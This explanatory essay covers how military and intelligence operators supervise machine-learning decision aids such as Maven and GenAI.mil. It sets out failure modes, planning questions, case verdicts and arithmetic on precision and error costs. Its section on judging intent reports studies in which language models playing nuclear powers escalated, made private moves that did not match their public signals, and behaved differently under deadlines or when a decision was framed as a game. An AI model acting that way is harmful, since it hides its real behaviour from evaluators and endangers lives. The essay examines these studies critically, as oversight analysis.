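# Training military and intelligence operators to supervise machine-learning systems, and deciding which operations should rely on them

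## What learned decision aids do and what it means to supervise them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use machine-learning software to sort imagery, propose targets, draft plans and summarise reports. This software is a decision aid, meaning that it gives a person an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation, which the person accepts or rejects. Much of the literature calls it an "AI decision-support system". The person is the operator, who may be an analyst or the commander who approves the action. Decision aids make mistakes, and armed forces rely on operators to catch them. Whether operators can do so depends on how they have prepared and what kind of operation they are working in, both of which someone has to decide.

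### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

Suppose a drone films a vehicle beside a line of trees. The video enters Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir builds for the US military, together with satellite images, radar, infrared and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations, reports more than 150 data sources. A vision model trained on millions of labelled images detects the vehicle, and a yellow box appears around it on the screen. The analyst's job is then to check the picture itself for a vehicle and a turret, and to find out whether any other reporting places armour in that area.

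Some systems output more than a label. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 study that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives an example in the committee's opening observations. An older style of output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A newer one gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. The analyst can't see "enemy" or "threat" in the image the way they can see a turret, so they have to find out what supports those judgements. The 85% is a score that the model computes from the resemblance between this image and its training images. It can be read as a frequency, 85 tanks in every 100 such detections, only if somebody has checked the scores against outcomes in similar conditions.

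Maven also draws blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon and a munition for each target. The operator checks that the weapon suits the surroundings and that the no-strike data are current. A clinic that opened last week, for example, may have no outline yet.

The commander receives a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular person or object. The law of armed conflict requires the commander to decide two matters that the software's output does not settle, namely whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The ICRC holds that a person must make these determinations, and that a commander who bases either one on a single system's output is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all the available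 information.

Suppose the software mistakes a tractor with a long boom for a tank. Every later step inherits the mistake, and the software proposes a munition suited to a tank. Holland Michel worries that software which merges many steps into one output leaves the human with a single yes-or-no decision, where previously there was a person at each step. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used roughly 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. Presumably many of those 2,000 people spent their days moving data between systems, and losing that work does no harm. But some of them were also looking at the images and could have noticed a misidentified vehicle.

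### Learned models and programmed software

Computers have helped with military decisions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A programmer wrote the rule for this calculation, anyone can read it, and somebody can find the faulty line if the answer is wrong. Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a tank looks like from above, so engineers choose a flexible mathematical function and adjust its parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The resulting rule is spread across the parameters, and an operator learns nothing useful by reading them.

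A trained image classifier with fixed parameters will normally return the same label for the same image every time, but the relation between the label and the truth is statistical. The ICRC is therefore slightly inaccurate when it contrasts deterministic software, which always produces the same output for a given input, with software that works on probabilities.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), written for military readers among others, uses a toy case to show how a learned model can go wrong where it has no examples. The true relation is the parabola y = x², but the learner sees only 11 points with small measurement errors and fits a curve through them. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but drifts away from it in a wide gap between two points, where there are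 no examples to constrain it. The model still returns a value in the gap, with no sign that it is a guess. An image classifier does the same in many more dimensions. It uses its training examples to estimate p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. If those examples include no tank under a camouflage net, an image of one falls in a gap, and the model may return "lorry" with a score of 97%. This is what people mean when they call a model confidently wrong.

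Some techniques estimate a model's uncertainty, for example by comparing the outputs of several models. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that these techniques require computing power and expertise, are often missing from commercial systems, and reduce the problem without removing it.

A model can also fail because the conditions in which people use it differ from the data it learned from, a problem called distribution shift. Developers usually measure accuracy on part of the original data that they held back from training, so the figure applies in the field only if conditions there resemble that data. Snow or a new sensor can cause a shift, and in war an opponent will try to cause one. Most models in service do not adapt, since their parameters stay fixed after training. Developers can retrain a model and issue a new version, but the new version has its own weaknesses, and some of what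 operators learned about the old one no longer holds.

Even without any shift, a good accuracy figure can mislead. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that is right on 95% of images but examines some items as 30 separate image patches. If errors on different patches are independent, the chance of at least one error on such an item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Fewer items will contain an error if the errors cluster, as they might on a badly lit item. Still, an operator who is told that a system is 95% accurate should ask whether that figure is per patch, per item or per some other unit.

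The examples so far have been narrow models, which choose from a short list of labels. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly computes a likely next word from the text so far, so it can produce an answer to any question. It also makes different kinds of errors. Stadelmann and colleagues report giving one a version of an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy who is the surgeon's son. Their version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because that is the answer in the many versions on the web, which were written to expose assumptions about gender. A newer model may well pass this test, but when a question closely resembles a common one, a model can still give the answer to the common one.

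Language models are harder to supervise than classifiers. An operator can check a classifier's label against the image, and a tester can count the wrong labels. A language model's wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one, so the operator has to check it against the source documents. If a summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, the operator cannot tell from the summary alone. A single accuracy figure also means little for a language model, because officers may use it for tasks as different as writing a memo and judging an enemy's intentions.

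### What the operator has to do, and the ways it goes wrong

Supervising a decision aid means checking its output, rejecting the output when it is wrong, and stopping use of the aid when conditions no longer suit it. The last task is easy to forget because it isn't tied to any single recommendation. For example, an operator can carefully check every yellow box the model draws all winter without asking whether the model should be used over snow.

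Operators can trust machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. According to the ICRC, the danger grows when the output fits what the user already expected. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. This also leads to errors, since a tired analyst working unaided can mistake tractors for tanks too. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the aid according to how accurate it is on the task at hand. For example, if a model detects vehicles more accurately over open desert than in towns, an analyst might accept most of its desert detections and check every one in a town.

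Decision aids differ from autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Those weapons have their own rules and negotiations. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the long debate over them has drawn attention away from decision aids, which may be more influential. They also distrust the word "support", because it implies that the software helps.

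A human is "in the loop" if nothing happens until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system proceeds by itself but a person may intervene. The tank strike above is an in-the-loop case. A single task can involve both arrangements, because a model that sorts imagery also decides, in effect, what nobody will look at. The analyst approves or rejects each box, but nobody reviews the frames without boxes. For those frames the analyst is on the loop at best, and the second form of automation bias, missing what the machine did not flag, causes harm there.

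Stadelmann and colleagues agree with the literature on "meaningful human control" that neither a person's presence nor a veto is enough if the process does not respond to that person's reasons. A person with the authority to reject a nomination but no second source to compare it with can supervise very little, despite being in the loop.

### What is in use in late 2026

In April 2017, Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the large joint headquarters that run US operations. In March 2026 the Pentagon's leadership ordered that Maven become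 a program of record, which gives it a lasting line in the budget.

Maven's user base has grown, although the counts differ. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users that March. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. The lower figure may be an older count or use a stricter definition of a user. Either way, use is growing, and not only in the United States. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters, reports that NATO bought Maven for its European command in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, while Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces.

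Maven is also now used for more kinds of work. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that a new licence opened the platform to every Marine command, including the reserves, in October 2026. Training materials were available online, and the service said it would publish an implementation plan separately. Operators are therefore less and less likely to be targeting specialists.

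GenAI.mil is a portal through which military and civilian staff use commercial language models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT by the end of August 2026. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early users writing memos, slides and award packages with it, and some officials doubting its answers. Units have since built their own tools. An Army captain told a conference that one of these cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That figure is the developer's own and doesn't measure errors.

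The user numbers for GenAI.mil are a muddle:

| Source | Date of figure | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| MeriTalk | February 2026 | over 1 million unique users since launch |
| The Decoder | June 2026 | 1.5 million daily users |
| Harper | September 2026 | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 nearly every day |
| Graham | September 2026 | more than 2 million users in one week |

These figures conflict. The portal cannot have had more than 2 million users in one week of September if only 1.7 million people had ever used it, so *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) must rely on officials who counted differently. The June figure in The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* looks like a running total that somebody relabelled as daily, since it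 falls between the first million reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* and the 1.7 million reported in September. Mazol's September figure is the most usable because he separated people who had tried the portal from people who depend on it. Of some 3 million personnel, a little over half had tried it and about a sixth used it nearly every day. Nobody has published a comparable count of users who have shown that they can catch a wrong answer.

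Mazol also said that the department would extend these models to its secret and top-secret networks. Language models are already used for more than office work. According to The Decoder, the US military used Anthropic's Claude for target analysis in the Iran war.

Ukrainian forces received target coordinates from Maven in 2022, as Tom's Hardware notes. Israel reportedly used targeting aids called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Nadibaidze and colleagues review Israel's use of these aids as one of their three main cases.

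American documents from late 2026 may say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because a September executive order required federal agencies to make that change. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon office behind Maven has changed its name accordingly. Its programs continue as before.

### Two decisions that depend on each other

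An operation relies on a decision aid to the degree that its result depends on the aid being right. A unit that uses Maven to choose which valley a drone should search next relies on it a little, since a wrong choice wastes a flight. If the unit fires at something because Maven put a yellow box around it, the result depends almost entirely on Maven being right.

A commander who permits strikes on that basis is assuming that the operators will catch most of the wrong boxes. That assumption may be false, depending on who the operators are and how they were trained. Trainers have to prepare operators for a specific operation. They need to know what mistakes the model tends to make there, what else the operator can consult, and how many minutes there are to consult it. If the operator will have no second source and no time, better training will not help much, and the remedy is to rely on the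 aid less.

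## Criteria for judging whether an operation should rely on a decision aid

Before an operation starts, someone has to decide how far it should rely on a decision aid, and few rules govern that choice. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). Commanders mostly have to work from criteria that researchers propose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a set written for commanders. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gave a first version, and *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) expanded it.

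### Scope, data and the human-machine team

CSET groups the ways a decision aid can fail into three categories: scope (what the aid is for), data (the data it was trained on and the inputs it receives), and human-machine interaction (what people do with its output).

Many scope failures come from using an aid for something its developers never tested. Distribution shift, which CSET calls a context shift, is one of them. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with overhead images of Houston, Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in the other two places because the landscape looks different. The example includes no measured drop in accuracy, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

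A change of user can be as harmful as a change of place. A tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer becomes risky when a senior commander uses it directly, because the commander might not notice a missing indicator that the officer would. Chatbots are prone to this because they can easily be given new users and tasks. Some early demonstrations presented a chatbot as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Such a product is hard to test because its intended task is barely specified.

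The remaining scope failures concern prediction. Weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though forecasters have physical laws and dense measurements to work from. People who forecast uprisings have neither. Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data anyone collects. Someone who tosses a coin thousands of times can establish that it is fair but still can't predict the next toss. An enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way, and the enemy commander may not have decided on it yet.

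Probasco and colleagues list poor quality, skew and scarcity as problems with data. Skew often has ordinary causes, such as a unit with a bad radio link that stops reporting its position, or a busy sensor that floods the system with reports from a single area. Scarcity is worse because it has no obvious fix. There have been at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from, and enemies hide their rarest equipment, so the things a commander most wants to find tend to have the fewest examples. When examples are scarce, Probasco and colleagues prefer traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on the context of the particular case.

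Human-machine interaction can fail because language models can invent justifications as well as facts. The reasons a model gives for a recommendation may have little to do with how it reached it, and research that Probasco and colleagues cite found that such explanations can make users more willing to accept wrong advice. Users also bring their own biases. Organisations tend to extend an aid that is easy to use to every task, and if it saves labour, headquarters has a reason to cut the staff who did the checking.

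As an example of restraint, they offer the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles near a ship. It can fire without a human command, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a known protocol. The example is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the main text, they suggest that some decision aids may suit only the most extreme situations, when tolerance for risk is high, but in the summary they warn that overreliance is especially harmful in extreme situations. Both can be true, because a ship's crew with a missile seconds away has nothing better than the gun, while a headquarters in a crisis usually has an alternative and may be in too much of a hurry to use it.

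Hoffman and Kim (2023), in a policy brief for CSET, consider a possible crisis between the United States and China and propose stricter limits. They would apply AI to narrow questions that suit it, reserve problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent for human judgment, and consider ruling AI out of some areas. They argue that leaders use AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about whether the AI itself is failing. Bad output at a critical moment could lead a government to escalate unintentionally.

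### Seven questions for a planner

CSET's headings describe kinds of failure, but a planner deciding whether to approve an operation needs questions, preferably ordered from those the developer's documents can answer to those that depend on the enemy and the unit. No single paper lists the seven questions below in this form. Some come directly from CSET, and others are inferences from its advice.

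1. Is the task narrow and stated? Probasco and colleagues and Hoffman and Kim both ask for this. A practical test is whether the planner can write the task in one sentence and a tester could then mark each output right or wrong. "Find vehicles in this video" passes, and "help the staff understand the enemy" does not.

2. Do the training data resemble the place of use? This is CSET's question too. The developer should be able to name the regions, seasons and sensors behind the data. If the developer cannot, the unit has to test the aid on its own recent data or assume that the answer is no.

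3. Do physical laws govern the outcome, or does somebody choose it? Probasco and colleagues want extra scrutiny of any forecast that does not rest on well-understood physics and directly applicable data. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land from its trajectory meets that standard. They also note that few military models beyond the physics-based ones have ever had adequate validation, although staffs go on using them.

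4. Can the operator check the output in the time available? Neither CSET paper asks this outright. It follows from their advice to judge the person and the machine as a single system, since a person without time to check contributes very little to that system. The planner needs to know how long a proper check takes and how often outputs arrive. If a check takes four minutes and a nomination arrives every 90 seconds, one operator can check three in eight.

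5. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it? CSET supplies part of this, because it wants criteria that reflect risk and deployments that a commander can reverse. But reversing a deployment is different from reversing an error. A commander can switch off a targeting aid after a wrong strike, and the people it killed are still dead. Units that know their error rates can go further and calculate the expected cost.

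6. Can an enemy corrupt the input? Probasco and colleagues mention deception and manipulated data. Hoffman and Kim go further and ask for safeguards that detect tampering. They also warn that discovering it can be dangerous in itself, since leaders who lose confidence in a critical system when war seems imminent may decide to escalate while they still can.

7. Can the unit work without the aid? This is another inference. CSET advises commanders to adjust or end a deployment as conditions change, but they can do so only if enough people still know how to do the job by hand. A headquarters that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 may not have that option.

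CSET doesn't explain how to combine the answers. Adding them up into a score would be a mistake, because a well-stated task does not make up for an error that nobody can catch. A more sensible rule is that a unit should not rely on an aid if the operator can't check its output and nobody can undo its errors, whatever the other answers are, unless every alternative is worse, as with the ship's gun. A bad answer to any other question is usually a reason to narrow the aid's job until the answer improves.

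### Five cases

In the 2024 version of the framework, Probasco and colleagues list predictive maintenance, resupply, target selection and early warning of war among the uses that governments and companies propose for AI, but they report no results on how well any system performs them. The answers in this table are therefore judgments about a typical system of each kind, and a particular product could be better or worse. The table adds imagery triage, which sorts footage so that analysts look first at what matters.

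| Question | Predictive maintenance | Imagery triage | Supply routing | Target nomination | Warning of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task narrow and stated? | Yes: which part to inspect | Yes: which clips show a vehicle | Yes: which lorry takes what, by which road | For the object, yes; for "enemy" or "threat", no | Rarely |
| Do the training data resemble the place of use? | Usually, until the unit moves to a new climate | Only a test on local imagery can tell | Current stock reports matter more than training data | Often not, since enemies hide equipment | No, past attacks are few and differ |
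| Physics or human choice? | Physics | Mostly physics, plus concealment | Mostly physics, plus ambushes | Both | Human choice |
| Can the operator check in time? | Yes, by opening the machine | Yes for clips at the top, no for the rest | The route, yes; the stock, only by asking units | Only with a second source and time to use it | Only the indicators, not the forecast |
| What does an error cost? | A wasted inspection, or a crash after a missed fault | A missed vehicle, which a later flight may find | A late delivery, or a lost convoy | Lives, with no way back | Surprise, or needless escalation |
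| Can an enemy corrupt the input? | With difficulty | Yes, with nets and decoys | Partly, by cutting roads or links | Yes, and has every reason to | Yes, attackers often try to deceive |
| Can the unit work without it? | Yes, with fixed inspection dates | Yes, but it watches less footage | Yes, slowly | Yes, with more staff and fewer targets | Yes |
| Verdict | Rely on it to add inspections | Rely on it to set the viewing order | Rely on it for draft plans | Use it only as a lead to confirm | Do not rely on the forecast |

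Predictive maintenance is the easiest of the five. Suppose a model uses vibration and temperature records from helicopter gearboxes to recommend which ones to open before they fail. Metal wears in regular ways, the fleet produces new training data every day, and a mechanic can look inside. But if the unit lets the model cancel scheduled inspections, nobody looks at the gearboxes it classifies as healthy, and a missed crack can kill a crew. The unit should let it cancel inspections only after mechanics have spent a long period opening those gearboxes anyway and comparing what they found with the model's classifications. A move to a dusty desert would be a reason to repeat the comparison.

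Imagery triage has a similar blind spot. Project Maven, which began with this kind of work, went from training algorithms to live operations in under a year, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. When a unit has more video than its analysts can watch, it makes sense to use the model to choose what they see first, because without it most of the footage would go unwatched. But the unit should also have someone watch a random sample of the clips the model ranked last. If analysts find vehicles in 3 of 300 such clips, about 1% of the low-ranked clips contain one, or roughly 200 in 20,000. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few finds, but it is much more useful than no estimate.

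A supply-routing aid does work that people find tedious and computers do well, such as assigning loads to lorries and lorries to roads. Most of its mistakes will come from bad inputs. A planner can tell from a map that a route crosses a destroyed bridge, but somebody has to ring a battery to find out that it has half the shells its last report claimed. A person who knows the enemy's habits should also approve any route through a threatened area, because an algorithm that always chooses the fastest road makes convoys easy to predict.

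Target nomination nearly fails these criteria. Recognizing a vehicle in an image is a reasonably narrow task, but the image does not establish that the vehicle is hostile, and the harm from an error is irreversible. A nomination can still be useful as a lead, like an informant's tip, provided that an operator confirms it from a source the software did not use. If there is no such source, or no time to consult it, the unit shouldn't act on the nomination, even if the law would allow it.

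Whether an operation should rely on a targeting aid also depends on whether the organisation keeps following its own procedure. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems were used under extensive oversight before October 2023 and that policy then shifted. One source said that staff no longer went through the targets one by one. If that account is right, a review that approved the systems in September would have been out of date within weeks, even if the software had not changed.

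Predicting that a government will decide to attack fails most of the criteria. There are few past cases, they differ from one another, and the people being predicted are trying to mislead the predictor. Warning that an attack has already begun is different, because software that detects a missile launch and calculates where the missile will land relies on physics. CSET makes an exception for such predictions.

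The 2024 paper suggests a less misleading way to present forecasts of human behaviour. Instead of displaying "90% chance of an uprising", a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. This wording is better because it prompts the user to ask which cases those were, but it doesn't solve the problem of scarce data. If the 90% means nine cases out of ten, a standard statistical interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 98%, even assuming that the next crisis resembles the earlier ones. The display should therefore show the number of cases beside the percentage.

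### Relying on an aid for some steps only

Most of these verdicts are to use the aid for only part of a job. To do this, a unit has to break the decision into steps and ask the questions about each. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) do something close to this for two military processes in *Beyond Targeting*, although their main purpose is to show where AI could save time. The tools they propose do not yet exist as complete systems.

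Their simpler process is keeping artillery supplied with ammunition. Planners first forecast how much each unit will fire. They then collect reports of what each unit has left, write an order for more, and plan the deliveries. Maven already holds current and planned targets, which helps with the forecast. It could also keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send, and routing software like the kind parcel companies use could plan the deliveries. The weak step is collecting the stock reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Army is working on a digital replacement.

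Applying the seven questions shows fairly clearly which outputs the unit can rely on. It can rely on software for the draft order and the routes, because a person can review both and change them before anything moves. It should not yet rely on the stock figures. A wrong stock figure produces a wrong order and then a well-planned delivery to the wrong place, and an operator who reviews only the delivery plan will not find the error.

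The other process is planning air strikes, which takes about 72 hours from guidance to execution. One of the two writers saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For each target, planners choose a weapon, find an aircraft that can deliver it, and arrange crews, escorts, tankers and radio frequencies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see high value in software that schedules the aircraft and writes out the orders, which are long and rigidly formatted. They are more cautious about using it to match weapons to targets and aircraft. They argue that software can gather information about what is available but cannot replace the planners' judgment. They also point out that some steps are dangerous without an aid, because commands now exchange spreadsheets and slides, which produces mismatched versions that can lead to civilian deaths or attacks on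 friendly forces.

Harder operations can also be split between the aid and people. In a target nomination, the aid can flag a vehicle and, after a person approves the strike, send the details to the artillery without anyone retyping the coordinates. People do the steps in between, including judging whether the vehicle is hostile and whether the strike is lawful. To warn of an attack, the aid can count the lorries at a depot and compare the number with last month's. If the number has risen, an analyst has to judge why.

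If the same operator approves every step in one sitting, using only what the software displays, splitting the operation into steps adds no independent check. To catch errors, the person between two steps needs some information that did not come from the previous step, such as a phone call to the battery or a second sensor's view of the vehicle.

### Judging intent and escalation

Hoffman and Kim advise leaving the question of what the enemy will do next to people. That advice needs testing against newer evidence, because an officer can now ask a language model and receive a fluent answer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games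 and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time in every turn. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Payne gave each of the 30 actions on the ladder a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The lowest option that involved using a nuclear weapon against a target had a value of 450.

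At least one side reached that level in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that concede something to the opponent. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The most important result for supervision is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but it won six of its eight matches with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every one. An evaluator who had tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

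Payne's data on forecasts are directly relevant to warning. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it falls within 50 points of the opponent's actual move on the escalation ladder. Claude's forecasts did so 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. However, large-scale exercises are at 40 on the ladder and a full-scale assault is at 80, so a forecast of exercises on the day of an invasion would count as exact.

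Some forecasts were also wrong when accuracy mattered most. In one 12-turn game, Claude held a large lead at turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

These results have serious limits, which most affect the headline figures on nuclear use. The rules award territory to the side that picks the higher rung, in proportion to the gap, so a player that holds back loses ground. In one scenario, players are told that success requires decisive nuclear action. The deadlines belong to particular scenarios, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate a deadline's effect from that of the story around it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times a rule that simulates accidents raised its move from a lower rung. Only Gemini chose all-out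 war deliberately, and it did so once.

The study is also a single-author preprint. It includes few games and no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Some of its figures are inconsistent. The main text puts the share of cases in which an opponent backed down after a nuclear strike at 18%, but an appendix puts it at 14%, based on just 28 turns. The models played national leaders, whereas a decision aid advises a person who can ignore it.

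The finding that language models are sensitive to framing does not depend on how much violence the rules encourage. It is therefore better supported than the claim that they are warlike, which would be a rash conclusion to draw from this experiment. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds some support for the framing finding. It reports an experiment on whether the language of the prompt alone changes the choices of nine models that advise a fictional country with a nuclear monopoly. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly about a nuclear launch, but all nine took part when the prompt presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal during testing is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do in service.

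Officers in a crisis routinely add framing to their questions without noticing, for example by mentioning a deadline or describing the opponent as desperate. If such details can change the model's answer, an operator can't easily tell whether the answer reflects the enemy or the wording of the question. This supports Hoffman and Kim's advice. A language model could still be useful for listing explanations that a staff has overlooked, because analysts can check each one against other evidence without relying on the model to rank them correctly.

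### Refusing an aid also costs lives

The obvious objection to all these criteria is that they cover the machine's errors but leave out the errors people make without it. People also misjudge enemies and misidentify targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

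The two strikes show that unaided people make terrible mistakes, but it is less clear that a decision aid would have prevented them. American officials blamed the Belgrade bombing largely on outdated maps and databases, and an aid using the same databases would have put the target in the same wrong place. Kunduz supports the objection better, because the US military's investigation found that the aircrew took off without the no-strike list that would have identified the hospital. Software that showed them the list might well have saved the people inside. But displaying a list doesn't require machine learning, so Kunduz is a reason to use better software, not specifically a learned model.

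The objection is right that the aid must be compared with the real alternative, not with perfection, but that alternative varies a great deal. For the ship's gun it is a missile hitting the ship, and for imagery triage it is footage that nobody watches. For a planned strike, the unit could often wait an hour, fly past again, ask a second analyst or not strike at all, but people who make the objection tend to imagine an exhausted analyst guessing in the same 90 seconds. Refusing the aid leads to more deaths only if the unit's actual options are worse than using it.

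An aid can also change how many decisions a unit makes, so comparing error rates is not enough. Suppose a staff working by hand nominates 10 targets a day and gets one wrong. With an aid, it nominates 100 and gets five wrong. The error rate has halved from 10% to 5%, but there are now five wrong targets a day instead of one. The extra correct strikes might shorten a battle and save more people than the extra errors kill, but someone has to argue for that separately, because the lower error rate does not show it.

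The best way to decide whether a particular operation should rely on a decision aid is to give operators past examples with known answers, have some work with the aid and others without it, and compare their mistakes and speed. This is easy for maintenance or imagery but nearly impossible for warning of an attack, because there are so few examples. That scarcity also leaves little evidence to support the objection to relying on an aid for attack warning.

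A decision not to rely on an aid should also come with a review date. The 18th Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco the test did not go especially well. But by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

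## Working out with numbers whether supervision makes a decision aid good enough

Operators catch some of a decision aid's errors and miss others, so a planner needs to know how many misses an operation can tolerate. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. The example here and all its rates are invented, and a real unit would have to measure its own rates.

Suppose an army films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The base rate, meaning the share of cases that are what the system is meant to detect, is 1%. A model correctly flags 90 of the launchers (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles (5%). Its precision, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%.

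The result is worse than most people expect from a model with those error rates, because there are 99 other vehicles for every launcher. A small error rate on the other vehicles therefore produces more flags than a high success rate on the launchers. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because the model classifies 95% of the vehicles correctly, while software that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

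The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The model is 18 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. The odds are then 18 to 99, which is a probability of 15.4%, as before.

### Adding the operator

Now an operator reviews each flag, accepting 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The second figure is the wrongful acceptance rate, the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. On average, 85.5 true flags and 49.5 false ones survive the review, and precision rises to 63%. The operator has removed nine-tenths of the false flags and wrongly rejected 4.5 launchers, but more than a third of the remaining flags are still false.

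If time pressure raises the wrongful acceptance rate to 40%, 198 false flags remain and precision falls to 30%, even though the model has not changed.

That kind of pressure arises easily. At ten minutes per flag, one analyst would need 97.5 hours, or about twelve eight-hour shifts, to check 585 flags. If headquarters wants the answer after one shift and has four analysts, they can spend a little over three minutes on each flag.

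Reviewing all 10,000 vehicles by hand would take about 1,667 hours. The model saves 94% of that labour, but nobody looks at the ten launchers it failed to flag. Reviewing every vehicle would not necessarily produce a more precise list, because the low base rate of launchers reduces an analyst's precision as much as the model's. An unaided analyst who recognised 95% of launchers and mistook only 1% of other vehicles for launchers would report 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles, a precision of 49%.

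### How sure the unit has to be

Whether 63% is good enough depends on what the unit does next. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, C2 the cost of wrongly not acting, and p the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it does harm only if the vehicle is something else. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when

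(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. A commander only needs to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, without expressing lives and munitions in a common unit. Elkan also advises measuring every outcome against the situation just before the decision. Otherwise, a staff could count the same launcher twice, as a gain if it is destroyed and as a loss if it survives.

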